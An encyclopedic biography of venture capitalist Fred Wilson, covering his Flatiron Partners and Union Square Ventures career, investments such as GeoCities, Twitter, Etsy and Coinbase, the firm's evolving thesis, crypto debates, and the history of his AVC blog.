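# Fred Wilson: venture capitalist, co-founder of Union Square Ventures and author of the AVC blog

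## Education and venture career before Union Square Ventures

Fred Wilson, born in 1961, is an American venture capitalist who invests other people's money in young companies in return for part ownership. His career began in 1987, according to *Fred Wilson*, his official biography from Union Square Ventures (USV). He has spent it in New York, where he co-founded the investment firms Flatiron Partners in 1996 and USV in 2003. USV was an early backer of Twitter, Tumblr, Etsy and Coinbase.

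He also writes the blog AVC, where he posted daily for many years. Venture investors mostly keep their prices, terms and mistakes to themselves, but Wilson put many of his online. Wilson's *Geocities*, for instance, goes through the valuations and side deals of his first great success. This is useful to founders, who may negotiate with a venture firm only a few times in their lives. One founder, who had pitched the podcasting company Anchor to Union Square Ventures without getting funded, later joined the firm and wrote on its blog about learning a lot about building a startup from reading AVC daily. In *Entrepreneurs Teach VCs to be VCs*, Wilson (2011) told a reader that his openness came from reflection after the dot-com crash.

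### How a venture fund works

A venture capital fund pools money to buy stakes in young companies. Most of the money comes from limited partners, outside investors such as pension funds and universities. The venture firm's general partners choose and oversee the investments and take a share of the profits. The fund also pays the firm a yearly management fee for salaries and rent.

In *Flatiron Partners*, Wilson described a fund as lasting ten years, with four or five years spent buying stakes in startups and then five or six spent managing those stakes and turning them back into cash. The fund gets cash when another company buys a startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. Until then, a general partner often sits on the startup's board, which can replace the chief executive.

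Results from venture investments are very uneven. An illustrative $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Ten fail and return nothing. Seven return what they cost, $35 million in all. Two return three times their cost, $30 million in all, and one returns thirty times its cost, or $150 million. The fund ends with $215 million. Without the gain from that one company, it would have ended with $65 million and lost more than a third of its investors' money.

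A general partner can therefore be wrong about most companies and still do very well. A few good years are also weak evidence of skill, since one investment may account for them. The Generalist, a newsletter on technology companies, argues in its history of USV that it takes a long time to tell a good investor from a lucky one, and Wilson's first two decades are a fair example.

### MIT, Wharton and Euclid Partners

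Wilson studied mechanical engineering at MIT and helped pay for it by writing code in a research lab. He then followed his future wife to New York. In *Finding Your Passion*, he recalled writing software there for the design of a new class of Navy ships. The job paid well but bored him. New York had hardly any technology industry at the time, and the good jobs were on Wall Street, so he looked for work that combined technology and finance and found venture capital. He told the journalist Sarah Lacy in *Risky Business* (2021) that the investors he approached all said he needed an MBA. He applied to three business schools and told each that he meant to become a venture capitalist. Wharton, at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted him, and he studied there from 1985 to 1987.

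Wilson got into venture capital through a lunch in 1986 with Bliss McCrum, a partner at a small New York firm called Euclid Partners. He has told the story in two ways. In *Finding Your Passion*, he says he wrote to every Wharton graduate in the business and only McCrum replied. In *I Got Lucky*, he says he phoned McCrum one Friday morning and ate a sandwich with him at noon. He got a summer job at Euclid, kept working there on Mondays and Fridays during his second year, and joined full time in 1987. This is why some biographies start his career in the mid-1980s and others in 1987.

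He began as a junior associate, researching deals for two partners who had been investing since around 1970. They taught him to find companies, structure investments and deal with limited partners. He seems to have become a general partner around 1991. That estimate comes from his 2011 list of the founders he had worked with in his first five years as a partner, which runs from deals of the early 1990s to one he sold in 1996.

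In Reboot's *Investing Trust* (2020), a podcast conversation with his later partner Jerry Colonna, Wilson called Euclid a comfortable place to learn but not a very successful firm. In *I Got Lucky*, he attributed its poor results to spreading small funds, of $25 million and $40 million, across biotechnology, medical devices, software, hardware and communications without being expert in any of them. Wilson had also never held an operating job in a company. He admired investors who knew one industry thoroughly and were the first its founders called.

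His best-known lesson from those years came from Jordan Levy and Ron Schreiber, who ran a company in Buffalo, New York. Wilson invested $2.5 million of Euclid's money in it in 1991 and began giving advice at his first board meeting. Levy cut him off, told him he knew nothing about the business, and said he would listen once Wilson had spent a week working in the company's various jobs. Wilson did, and he told Reboot that he did not learn that much about the business, but he got to know the two founders and talked less at board meetings afterwards.

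Two other Euclid investments shaped Wilson's later career. One was Multex, founded by Isaak Karaev, which distributed investment research electronically. Its board also included Brad Burnham of AT&T Ventures, with whom Wilson would later start USV. The other was FreeLoader, founded by Mark Pincus and Sunil Paul, which delivered web content to users' computers without their having to visit a page. The Generalist reports that Euclid invested $250,000 and then another $1 million, that the Japanese company SOFTBANK invested $1.6 million, and that FreeLoader sold for $38 million in cash and stock eight months after its founding. The buyer's shares then fell steeply, which reduced the gain. Still, after a decade in which he thought his career was going nowhere, Wilson had found a field in which nobody else had experience either.

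### Flatiron Partners

The sale of FreeLoader led directly to Wilson's own firm. In *Sixteen Years Ago*, Wilson wrote that SOFTBANK offered him a job on its American investment team and that he persuaded it to back a new firm in New York instead. His partner would be Colonna, a former technology journalist who had spent a little over a year investing for CMGI, an internet company with a venture arm. Colonna thought two backers would be safer than one, and they brought in Chase, the bank. SOFTBANK and Chase each promised $75 million. Wilson called the result "basically" a pledge fund, in which backers pay in their money one investment at a time.

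Accounts of who owned Flatiron differ slightly. Wilson has described himself, his co-founder Colonna, SOFTBANK and Chase as its four partners. Feld, a venture capitalist then at SOFTBANK's investment arm, wrote that Wilson and Colonna owned the firm and that SOFTBANK and Chase were its limited partners. Feld was probably describing the legal arrangement and Wilson how closely the four worked together.

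Flatiron's first investment was Yoyodyne, an online marketing company run by Seth Godin. By 1998 it had backed eleven companies, five of them in the New York area, typically with about $5 million each. InvestmentNews' 1998 article *CHASE FOR INTERNET VENTURES HEIGHTENS* reported that Flatiron had not yet written off any of them. It also described a second fund of $300 million, all from Chase, because SOFTBANK had left to concentrate on its own fund. Some later accounts put the second fund at $500 million. According to the gossip site Gawker, Flatiron invested $570 million in total, more than the $450 million of the two announced funds, so Chase may well have added money after 1998.

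Flatiron had no investment thesis, meaning no written statement of which companies it would back and why. Wilson told Lacy that the strategy was to invest in anything with the word "Internet" on it, and compared it to a gold rush. Flatiron ended up with 55 companies, among them the financial news site TheStreet.com, the delivery service Kozmo, the Latin American web portal StarMedia and *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about the internet business.

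Flatiron did extremely well for a while. Wilson wrote in *I Got Lucky* that the first $150 million became $750 million in three years. He played this down in *The Business Insider Interview*, saying that anyone who failed to make money in venture capital between 1996 and 2000 was bad at it, and that Flatiron was "OK".

### GeoCities

Much of that gain came from GeoCities, which had started as Beverly Hills Internet. It let people build their own web pages and grouped the pages into communities. Colonna knew the company from CMGI, which had bought half of it for $2 million. In 1996 he and Wilson each picked a promising company from his old firm's portfolio. Wilson chose Multex, and Colonna chose GeoCities.

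Flatiron proposed to lead an $8 million investment at a "pre-money" valuation of $10 million, the agreed value of the company before the new investment. The new shares would make up 8/18 of the company, or about 44%. David Bohnett, the founder, disliked this because he had already sold half the company cheaply and held less than 35%. Over dinner in Manhattan, Wilson offered him 500,000 options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, equal to about a tenth of the company. Bohnett agreed. CMGI, which could block the deal, held out until it got half of the options. Wilson estimated that the 500,000 options were worth $234 million three years later.

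The partners also gave up part of their allocation, $3.5 million in all, to Intel and to InnoCal, a venture firm close enough to GeoCities' Los Angeles offices to monitor the company. Within six months GeoCities was running through its cash without financial controls, and InnoCal straightened out its accounts.

In the summer of 1997 GeoCities' existing investors put in $5 million more at four times the earlier share price. Around the turn of the year Yahoo and SOFTBANK bought in at a valuation of $225 million, and Flatiron and Chase sold them a third of their stake for almost ten times what they had paid for it. That sale returned about three times their whole original investment. GeoCities went public in August 1998 and was soon worth about $800 million. In 1999 Yahoo bought it, paying in its own stock.

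Sources disagree on the price Yahoo paid. Wilson puts it at $3.5 billion, including employee options that Yahoo took over, while Gawker gives $3.6 billion and The Generalist $3.7 billion. Wilson's figure is preferable because he kept the investment papers, but the differences are small, and the value of a payment in shares changes with the market.

Flatiron's gain from GeoCities is harder to establish. Gawker reports $400 million, and a rough calculation supports that as a value on paper. Wilson wrote that the $3.5 million he gave to other investors would have become $500 million, a multiple of about 143, and InvestmentNews put Flatiron's stake at $4 million. Two-thirds of $4 million at that multiple is roughly $380 million. But The Generalist maintains that Flatiron never realised gains of that size, because Yahoo's shares fell from a high of $118.75 in January 2000 to $9 in September 2001.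 Wilson has said that he sold all his own Yahoo shares after the company made little effort to keep GeoCities' chief executive, Tom Evans, but this doesn't establish when the fund or its backers sold theirs.

### The crash and what he took from it

eWEEK's *Silicon Alleys Vanishing Act* (2001) describes how the boom ended in New York. Technology shares began to slide in April 2000, planned stock market listings fell through, and from September startups ran out of money and laid off staff or went bankrupt. A venture firm in that position can neither sell its companies nor easily find anyone to share the cost of keeping them alive. Flatiron stopped making new investments in the summer of 2000 and closed as a firm in early 2001, which is why both years appear as its end.

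Wilson blames the crash, but Flatiron's dependence on Chase cannot have helped. Chase became part of J.P. Morgan Chase on December 31, 2000, and American Banker's *In Brief* reported that the new company was merging its private equity units. According to Gawker, Flatiron's staff of 25 moved to the bank, while Wilson, Colonna and their third partner, Bob Greene, continued to look after the portfolio companies.

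Of the 36 companies left, Wilson told Lacy, Flatiron shut a dozen and sold another dozen for modest sums. The remaining dozen, including the audience-measurement company comScore and the Latin American marketplace Mercado Libre, created almost as much value between 2005 and 2010 as Flatiron's investments had between 1996 and 2000. The worst losses were still heavy, including one on Kozmo that Wilson put at $25 million and Gawker at $20 million.

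He gave his most public account of all this at MIT on 13 April 2017 (date from Wilson, 2017, *My Talk At MIT*), in the first lecture of a series named after Georges Doriot, a pioneer of venture capital. "We made a fortune and we lost it in the blink of an eye," he said, according to MIT Sloan's *What Fred Wilson learned from Flatiron Partners’ failure*. This slightly overstates the loss. He had told Lacy that Flatiron made its investors far more than it lost them, and the lost fortune was largely on paper.

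The lecture's first lesson was that big mistakes are useful to people who take the time to study them, as Wilson did for two years after the closure. He also said that the best time to invest in an idea is when nobody else believes in it, provided the investor believes in it and knows why. Flatiron fit that description in 1996, when his peers thought he was crazy to bet on a "niche" like the internet, but the firm was still investing in 1999, when everybody believed in it.

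Wilson also learned that a venture capitalist's customers are the founders, not the people who supply the money, and that his main job is to cheer the founders on. The lecture's slogan leaves out a limit to this support, which he learned at StarMedia. He sat on its board while it rose to a stock market value of $2 billion and then, as he told Reboot, went bankrupt. He had known that the founders were out of their depth but left them in charge out of loyalty. He came to think that the board had owed it to the employees and customers, as well as the shareholders, to remove them. By about 2014 he had told between ten and twenty founders that it was time to go.

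Wilson drew a narrower lesson from the magazine *The Industry Standard* and resolved never again to take a minority stake in a company that a corporation controls. Pat McGovern, who headed the magazine's controlling owner, IDG, said its yearly revenue fell from $200 million to $50 million while its fixed costs stood at $120 million. He blamed the magazine's management for turning down an offer of $400 million or more. Wilson, in *The Industry Standard*, called that "revisionist history" and remembered Colonna returning from a board meeting to report that IDG had blocked the sale to keep the title from a competitor.

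The most influential lesson Wilson drew from Flatiron's record was that its failures had mostly moved existing businesses onto the internet, while its successes used the ability of everyone online to send as well as receive. His example of the first kind was putting a newspaper online, and his example of the second was eBay, whose users supply the goods. He also decided that startups should spend very little until they had something that worked. In the autumn of 2003, he and Burnham formed Union Square Ventures, and this time they wrote down what they intended to invest in.

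## Union Square Ventures: investment ideas, companies and board roles

Wilson and Burnham became partners through Tacoda, an online advertising company that Dave Morgan was starting. Burnham, who had left AT&T Ventures, was advising Morgan. Morgan told The Generalist that no venture firm was going to back advertising technology in 2001, so he turned to individuals. Wilson liked the pitch and persuaded several venture capitalists to invest their own money. By early 2003, Wilson and Burnham were each privately asking Morgan what he thought of the other as a partner.

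They founded USV that October, but raising the first fund took about eighteen months. The first $20 million was especially hard to find. The University of Texas's investment company then committed, which encouraged others, and about two dozen institutions eventually supplied $125 million. According to *Fred Wilson at Union Square Ventures*, a profile Brian Nichols wrote for an investing community he co-founded, Wilson has dated the first closing, when the earliest limited partners signed, to November 2004 and the last to February 2005. USV counts its anniversaries from 2004, when the two men began to invest the fund, which is probably why some profiles give that as the founding year.

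Tacoda was one of USV's first investments, and AOL bought it a few years later for $275 million. The Generalist writes that USV often owned 15 to 20% of its successful companies at exit. A stake of that size in Tacoda would have brought in between $41 million and $55 million, an excellent start for a $125 million fund. The Generalist also writes that the sale nearly returned the whole fund, but that looks like an overestimate, because it would have taken a stake of more than 40%.

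### The investment thesis

Unlike Flatiron, USV worked from a written investment thesis. A thesis lets a small partnership turn down most pitches quickly and seek out the few companies that fit.

USV's early thesis centred on network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. A newcomer has good reason to join the bigger of two messaging services, for example, because it has more people to message. In a marketplace, more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers. Investors like network effects because a competitor can copy a company's software much more easily than it can lure away all of its users at once.

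Nichols traces three published versions of the thesis. The 2012 version called for engaged users, a distinctive user experience and a network that competitors would struggle to recreate. In 2015 USV added the infrastructure that other companies build on, networks for particular markets, and open data that no single company controls. The 2018 version described trusted brands that broaden access to knowledge, capital and well-being through networks, platforms and protocols. A platform is a service on which other people build products, and a protocol is a set of shared rules that lets different programs work together, such as the rules for sending email. Rebecca Kaden, who joined as a partner in 2017, wrote the 2018 version, so its wording shouldn't count as Wilson's.

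In the AVC post *The Evolution Of The USV Thesis (and usv.com)*, Wilson explained that the thesis mostly changes by adding new areas while keeping old ones. He was certain only that it would look different in a few years. A thesis that only grows will exclude less and less, and "access to knowledge, capital and well-being" already covers a large part of the economy. Wilson illustrated the change with a chart by his partner Andy Weissman, but it left out companies that USV had sold or that had closed, so nobody could use it to judge which ideas had made money. Still, each version of the thesis is dated, so outsiders can compare what the firm believed with what happened afterwards, which few venture firms make possible.

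### "Don't Automate, Obliterate"

In 2015 Wilson published a short post whose title came from a 1990 article by Michael Hammer in *Harvard Business Review*. One of his partners retold the argument in Union Square Ventures' *Obliterate, Don't Automate*. Wilson and his colleagues had found that their best investments were in companies that did away with the way an existing market worked, rather than companies whose software made it more efficient.

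Twitter, one of the partner's own examples, shows how to apply the test. It let anyone publish to anyone without a publisher in between, and a newspaper could not easily copy that without giving up control over what appeared under its name. If a startup had instead sold newspapers a faster system for putting articles online, it would have collected a fee, but editors would still have chosen what to print and the newspapers would have kept their relationship with readers. Wilson had drawn much the same distinction from Flatiron's record.

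The test is easier to apply in hindsight. Wilson wrote the post eight years after USV invested in Twitter, and a company that obliterates a market looks, in its first year, much like any other risky startup. Twitter also became a gatekeeper itself, able to suspend the accounts of people who depended on it.

In the essay, the partner extends the idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that the internet took power from those who controlled distribution and that AI will take it from those who control expertise. The main example is Doctronic, a USV company that offers an AI doctor on a phone and can legally write prescriptions, starting in Utah. This is a harder case than Twitter because prescribing, unlike posting a message, requires a state's permission.

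### Twitter, Tumblr and Etsy

USV's first fund also held Zynga, the online games company that Mark Pincus founded after FreeLoader. Wilson called it the firm's first "high impact exit". Zynga went public at a valuation of $7 billion, and The Generalist puts USV's return at 65 times its investment. The fund as a whole had reportedly returned about fourteen times its invested capital by 2018.

Wilson wrote the firm's announcements for Twitter, Etsy and Coinbase, and Nichols draws on them for USV's reasoning at the time. USV invested in Twitter's Series A in 2007. A Series A is usually a startup's first large investment from venture firms. Wilson was interested in a form of public communication that did not require people to be online at the same time. He also pointed to the tools that outside developers were already building around the service. He said he did not know how Twitter would make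 money.

Burnham recalled little competition for the deal, partly because Twitter's founders were not the hard-charging kind that investors usually look for. USV led a $5 million round. The Generalist puts USV's stake at roughly a third, which would value the company at about $15 million. Twitter later went public at a valuation of $14.2 billion, more than 900 times as much. USV's gain per dollar would have been smaller, since new shares issued to later investors dilute earlier stakes.

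An investor told The Generalist that Tumblr, a blogging service, was another company in the first fund whose founder would not have appealed to most New York investors. Yahoo bought Tumblr in 2013 for about $1.1 billion.

Wilson shares the credit for USV's investment in Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, with Albert Wenger, who found it. Wenger, a computer scientist, had helped run Delicious, a USV-backed bookmarking company, and joined USV as a venture partner after Yahoo bought Delicious. Wilson joined Etsy's board and announced the investment in June 2006, stressing how engaged Etsy's community was and how well the site suited its sellers. USV's portfolio list dates the investment to 2007, but the announcement refers to a financing the week before, so 2006 is right. USV invested again in 2008, and Etsy went public in 2015 at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

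Several of USV's other successes came from Wilson's partners. Burnham reportedly knew the founders of Indeed, a job search site, before USV existed. Indeed raised only $5 million before it sold for $1 billion. Wenger's technical knowledge led the firm to companies that make tools for programmers, such as MongoDB and Twilio. One person told The Generalist that Wilson and Burnham would never have invested in MongoDB without Wenger.

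### Passing on Airbnb

USV's best-documented missed investment is Airbnb. Wilson wrote in the AVC post *Airbnb* (2011) that the founders visited USV in early 2009, while they were at Y Combinator, a programme that gives new startups small amounts of money and extensive advice. Airbnb was then a marketplace for air mattresses on the floors of people's apartments, and USV's partners could not imagine these as the next hotel room. They loved the founders but "focused too much on what they were doing at the time".

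The founders had kept the company going by selling 500 boxes of Obama-themed breakfast cereal at $40 each, for a total of $20,000. Wilson asked for a box and kept it in USV's conference room as a reminder to back great entrepreneurs whatever they pitch, as long as it is a kind of business USV invests in.

The next day, Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham (2011) published *Subject*, which contains the emails in which he had tried to talk Wilson into the deal, so Wilson's memory can be checked against them. Graham introduced the founders on 23 January 2009 and predicted that Airbnb could become as big as eBay. Two days later Wilson replied that his partnership was already debating the idea. Graham advised him to meet the founders before debating it, because Y Combinator's own doubts had vanished once it met them. By 1 February USV's two junior staff were enthusiastic, but "the three 'old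 guys' didn't get it". Wilson reported meeting the founders on 13 February.

Four days after that meeting, he compared Airbnb to Etsy and thought it could take over the bed-and-breakfast market, but he doubted it could take on hotels. Even so, he thought short-term rooms, second homes and similar lodgings added up to "a pretty big opportunity". He also introduced the company to another venture firm, Foundry. In his last email, on 21 February, he raised the new problem that many of Airbnb's hosts also listed their rooms on competing sites. He wrote that he was interested and still gathering data. The published emails end there, without a refusal.

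Wilson's account is therefore right about the outcome but oversimplifies the reasons. By mid-February he understood that Airbnb was about much more than air mattresses, but he still worried about the size of the market and about hosts listing elsewhere. The second concern is sensible for an investor in network effects, because hosts who can advertise on five sites at once have little reason to stay with any one of them. USV's network-effects thesis, which had helped it find Etsy, may have made it slower to back Airbnb.

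Wilson's lesson from Airbnb, that he should have overlooked the idea because the founders were so good, is also hard to reconcile with USV's investment in Twitter. The Generalist concludes that USV won that deal because it was willing to overlook rough edges in founders when the idea was good enough. Both can be true, but a firm that followed both rules would turn down very few companies.

### Blockchains, tokens and Coinbase

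In November 2011, a few months after the Airbnb post, Wilson said publicly that he was interested in bitcoin as an investment. Morgan remembers USV telling its companies as early as 2010 that crypto was the future. At a meeting of its founders around that time, the firm acted out how bitcoin works, using numbers written on pieces of paper.

Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions kept by many computers instead of one owner, and payments don't need a bank's approval. To pay someone, a user sends out a message with a cryptographic signature, which is a code made with a secret key. Anyone can use the signature to check which key was used to sign the message and that nobody has changed it. Computers on the network collect these messages into blocks. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old payment would alter that block's fingerprint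 and break the link to every later block. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by searching for a number that meets a set condition, and the winner receives new bitcoins.

A token is a unit that people can own and transfer on a blockchain. Some tokens serve as money, and others let holders pay for a service or vote on how it is run. Owning a token is different from owning shares in the company that created it. In late 2016 USV bought a stake in Protocol Labs, the company behind Filecoin, a system for storing files on many people's computers. Filecoin has its own token, whose price can move separately from the company's value.

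Wilson's interest in this makes sense because a company usually controls a successful network and can change its rules or shut people out. A blockchain could in principle let people have the network without the controlling company.

USV's first bitcoin investment was in a fairly conventional company, Coinbase, where customers could buy and store bitcoin. USV led its $5 million Series A in 2013 and invested again in later rounds. When announcing the first investment, Wilson argued that bitcoin needed to become easier to use, easier to get and more secure. USV sold 28% of its holding before Coinbase listed its shares in April 2021 and still owned 7.3% of the company. That remaining stake was reportedly worth $4.6 billion at the market price after the first day of trading. An institutional investor told The Generalist that the 2012 fund was USV's best, which The Generalist credits largely to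 Coinbase.

### The case against crypto investing

Critics of crypto argue that most people buy tokens hoping to resell them at a higher price, and that fifteen years of investment have produced few services that ordinary people need. Venture firms can make the problem worse, since they often buy tokens early at low prices and can later sell them to the public. Coinbase is a good example for the critics because it made USV a fortune as a place to trade, and because its customers trust a company to hold their coins, which bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary.

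Wilson's side has responded that crypto is a new layer of the internet and that prices are secondary. Morgan said USV always saw it as a "next generation internet operating system play", not as a bet on rising prices. Morgan is a friend of USV, which funded Morgan's company, but the description fits what the firm wrote about Coinbase in 2013. When the news site CoinDesk ran a headline in September 2017 saying that Wilson predicted a "big" cryptocurrency crash, he complained in a post on USV's website that it had done him a disservice.

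Wilson has partly conceded the critics' point about usefulness. He forecast that in 2026 better products would hide the complexity of blockchains, so that people could make transactions without caring which one they were using. He made a similar case for Coinbase in 2013. If ease of use was still a forecast thirteen years later, the critics were right that it had taken a very long time. Union Square Ventures is more upbeat in a post on its website about another investment, writing that crypto has kept many of its promises "to a nontrivial degree" and that millions of people use it every day, though Wilson may not share that view.

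Investors have become reluctant to use the word "crypto". Andreessen Horowitz, whose crypto arm has raised nearly $10 billion over five funds, is removing the word from that arm's name, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. In November 2026, Union Square Ventures' home page listed AI, robotics, energy, consumer products, money and biotech among its categories. Crypto presumably now comes under "money".

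### Board seats and his position at USV

Etsy is Wilson's longest-running board role. In a post that also appears on the Union Square Ventures website, he described himself as chair of Etsy's board and as an investor and director since the mid-2000s. Biographies often repeat such titles for years after they change, so Etsy's annual proxy statement is a better guide to its current directors. Wilson has also stayed involved in crypto by joining the board of Ephemera, a messaging startup that raised $20 million to compete with Signal and WhatsApp, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Union Square Ventures News & Updates*.

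Wilson remains an active partner at USV, while most of his long-time colleagues have stepped back. On 8 October 2026 the firm announced $900 million in new funds. Wilson wrote the announcement with Kaden, Nick Grossman and Michael Mignano, and Nichols reports that Wilson is still on the core investment team. According to *Union Square Ventures*, F4 Fund's profile of the firm for founders seeking money, Burnham, Wenger, Weissman and John Buttrick moved to supporting roles. Mignano became a general partner, although USV had once turned down his podcasting company, Anchor. Older descriptions of Wenger as the firm's unofficial head are out of date, as is F4 Fund's own team list, which still has Wenger and Weissman as partners.

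USV also announced a change of strategy. It had long kept its funds small, and The Generalist reported that its latest early-stage fund was $275 million. That figure is not directly comparable with the $900 million, which covers more than one fund. USV now wants to lead more rounds, support companies for longer and invest in robotics, manufacturing and energy, which need more capital than websites do. F4 Fund summarises the new thesis in four parts. USV will back AI companies that obliterate markets, and companies that gather data nobody could reach before, for example through sensors and robots. It also expects demand for AI that serves its users' interests better on trust, security, memory and cost. Finally, energy investments, which had a separate thesis, will become part of the main fund.

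## The AVC blog and its machine imitations

Wilson started AVC on Typepad, a blogging service, in September 2003, a month before he and Burnham founded Union Square Ventures. *Mining a VC* (Bugra, 2015) dates the first post to September 23. It had six short paragraphs, and Wilson quoted the end of it in AVC's *Fifteen Years* (2018). He wrote that he liked reading blogs, thought he had a lot to say, and didn't know whether he would write often or rarely.

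A few venture capitalists were already blogging when Wilson started AVC. In his 2005 post *Setting The Record Straight*, he wrote that VentureBlog, not AVC, was the longest-running venture capital blog. VentureBlog started in February 2003, and Wilson used to check it every day.

The early posts cover a wide range of subjects. In AVC's *Posts from October 2003*, Wilson complains that spam is getting past his Postini filter, then admits that his office had set it up wrongly. He predicts that the industry will fix spam within twelve months. He calls Google's search "still pretty bad", compares two Democratic presidential campaigns and passes on a description of irregular heartbeats. He also names companies he has invested in, including Tribe.net, a social network for classified ads run by Mark Pincus. By the third year he had mostly narrowed the blog to technology, startups and venture capital.

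In AVC's *Posts from September 2013*, Wilson counted 6,232 posts in the blog's first ten years, or about 1.7 a day. At first he sometimes posted four or more times a day, often only a few lines. Twitter and Tumblr later gave him other places for short notes, and about five years in he settled on one post a day. He kept closely to that pace, publishing 1,801 posts in the 1,826 days after the tenth anniversary, which brought the total to 8,033 by September 2018.

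Wilson wrote first thing in the morning and could not imagine planning a post more than ten minutes ahead. He turned down requests for a book because he couldn't imagine writing in a format that has an end. When readers pointed out that he had typed "buy" for "but", he left the mistake in, reasoning that he and AVC were both informal.

By 2022 he was posting about once a week and was relieved to have given up the daily habit, as he wrote in AVC's *Posts from Weblogs*. The blog catalogue ooh.directory counted 55 posts in the fifteen months from September 2022, though it may have missed some. Wilson used to write in the two hours before anyone else woke up, but he explained in AVC's *Posts from 2023* that he now slept through them, which was one reason he posted less often.

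### Readers and regular features

Wilson insisted in *Personal Publishing* that AVC was "a Fred Wilson blog", not a venture capital blog, though he was sure that most of its readers were entrepreneurs or others who wanted an investor's view. Google's visitor counter recorded about 9.5 million different visitors between late 2005 and September 2013. Over roughly the last six of those years, 8,916 people left comments, or about one visitor in a thousand. William Mougayar, a regular commenter, put his own total at about 18,000 comments in 2018. By 2022 the community of commenters was gone, and Wilson has blamed spam and trolls for largely driving him away from blogging and commenting. The blog still had about 100,000 subscribers in 2023.

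Wilson believes that readers suggested all of his weekly series. MBA Mondays taught readers how to run a startup, and he said in 2018 that people were still finding it and reading it from start to finish. He kept writing such lessons after he stopped posting daily. In one from 2023, he recommends that a chief executive's board members and direct reports all assess the chief executive's work every year. He had often seen boards think little of a chief executive who led a team very well, and he had also seen boards love one whose team did not. In another lesson, he asks established companies how they would attack their own business if they were a startup. A company that charges $10,000 a month might realise that a rival could offer the same thing free.

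Posts announcing investments are usually short. One that appears alongside USV's *I've Moved Onchain* (2024) reports that the firm joined an early financing of Code, a payments app, and points readers to Code's announcement.

His Friday posts were lighter. On Funding Friday he presented projects that were raising money from the public, including many bars, restaurants and bakeries. On Fun Friday he sometimes asked readers to predict the news. In September 2013 he asked whether the United States would default on its debt, and correctly guessed that it would not. Both series lapsed, but he later revived them because of Blackbird, a Union Square Ventures portfolio company through which restaurants were raising money.

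The blog's lasting feature is a pair of posts around New Year. "What Happened" reviews the year that is ending, and "What Will Happen" looks ahead. Wilson was still publishing forecasts in January 2026, when Cryptonewz (2026) reported his prediction about easier crypto products. The pair is useful because he has to revisit his forecast a year later. At the end of 2023 he admitted that his forecast had missed ChatGPT, the biggest new thing in technology, although OpenAI had launched it about a month before he wrote the forecast.

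He had also left out the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served many startups, although USV had been discussing the possibility internally for several months when he wrote the forecast. He may have thought it unlikely, or he may have kept quiet because a well-known investor who publicly doubts a bank can help start a run on it. Either way, the forecasts are not a full record of what he was thinking.

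### How the blog helped him invest

Wilson also tried out new products on AVC. He used to add almost any new web tool to the site, until the page took a minute or more to load. The best example of what he got from this is Disqus, which makes commenting software. In August 2007 its founders demonstrated it on AVC while on stage at Y Combinator. Wilson asked them to let him answer comments by replying to an email, a feature he had long wanted from Typepad, and they had it working before the weekend was over.

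Wilson had learned as a customer that Disqus solved a real problem and that its founders worked fast, which is hard to learn from a pitch. USV invested in the company. Comments on AVC rose from about 5,500 a year under Typepad to about 22,000 a year under Disqus, but the audience was also growing, so Disqus doesn't account for the whole increase. Wilson wrote in 2013 that playing with new things on AVC had become his main approach to investing, and he listed Twitter, Tumblr, FeedBurner and SoundCloud among the results.

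Blogging also brought founders to him. In AVC's *Posts from March 2021*, he explained that he and his partners were writing about crypto and the climate partly to meet entrepreneurs working on both. Soon after two of his partners posted on the subject, the firm was talking to several projects. He has also doubted that USV would have achieved what it did without AVC. This probably gives the blog too much credit, since Indeed and Etsy came to the firm through his partners.

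Wilson often writes about companies he partly owns, which is a drawback for readers. In March 2021 he praised Dapper Labs, which sells digital basketball collectibles, on the day news of its latest financing came out. When he recommended a review process to chief executives, he also promoted Bolster, a USV company that sells it "at a very reasonable price". He devoted another post, which appears in AVC's *Posts from machine learning*, to a new way to search Etsy by photograph.

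Wilson disclosed his interest in all three cases, in the first sentence of the Etsy post. Disclosure helps a reader discount the praise, but it doesn't make up for the posts he couldn't write. A director who thinks a company is failing can hardly announce it on a blog, and Wilson has acknowledged that he will now say many things only in private. AVC is therefore a much better guide to how he thinks than to which of his companies are doing well.

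### Mirror, Paragraph and AVC.xyz

Wilson has long cared about controlling the place where he publishes. After leaving Typepad, he ran AVC on his own domain with WordPress, free software he could move between hosting companies. He warned that writers on Medium or Substack could be thrown off and lose all their posts and followers.

In March 2021 he took this further with Mirror, a blogging service built on web3, meaning that it used blockchains and let users hold their own accounts and assets. Writers had to compete for a place on Mirror, and Wilson came tenth, just high enough to get in. His first post there is dated 18 March, and for some time Mirror carried copies of what he published on AVC.com. In November 2023 he joined a similar service, Paragraph, which let him use the address AVC.xyz. After posting on AVC.com in January 2024, he didn't post there again until May, when he announced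 in AVC's *I've Moved Onchain* (2024) that he was leaving that site for good, apart from the occasional copy.

One of his three complaints about the old site was that his posts sat in a closed database, which he hosted himself. The new services store them on Arweave, a blockchain for keeping files, where he expects them to remain even if he stops paying for hosting. Anyone can read the AVC.com archive, so "closed" is a slight overstatement, but a website eventually disappears when nobody pays for it.

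He also complained that AVC.com was not "composable", meaning that other people could not build on it. But they had been doing so for years. Bugra had used the posts to study which topics rose and fell, and in 2022 Joe Hovde charted nineteen years of them. A blockchain makes this easier because any developer can access the posts without the blog's software.

Wilson's last complaint was that neither he nor his readers had a portable identity. On a web3 service people sign in with a wallet, a program that holds their secret keys, and its address stays the same from one service to the next. Wilson also signs his posts with his wallet, a practice he has since connected with AI. He hoped that developers would use wallet addresses to build reputation systems, which mattered to him after his years of fighting trolls. But a troll can open a new wallet in minutes, so the system is better at recognising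 trusted people than at keeping others out. Mistakes with a wallet can also be expensive. In September 2023 Wilson approved several fraudulent transactions while waiting for his luggage at an airport, and a thief took 46 pieces of digital art and other collectibles from him. He recovered 38 of them, mostly by buying them back.

The May 2024 announcement was also about business. Paragraph was taking over Mirror, and USV, which had invested in both, would be a major shareholder in the combined company. The Block covered the deal in *Paragraph raises $5 million from USV and Coinbase Ventures*. Wilson disclosed the firm's stake, but only after inviting readers to subscribe at AVC.xyz.

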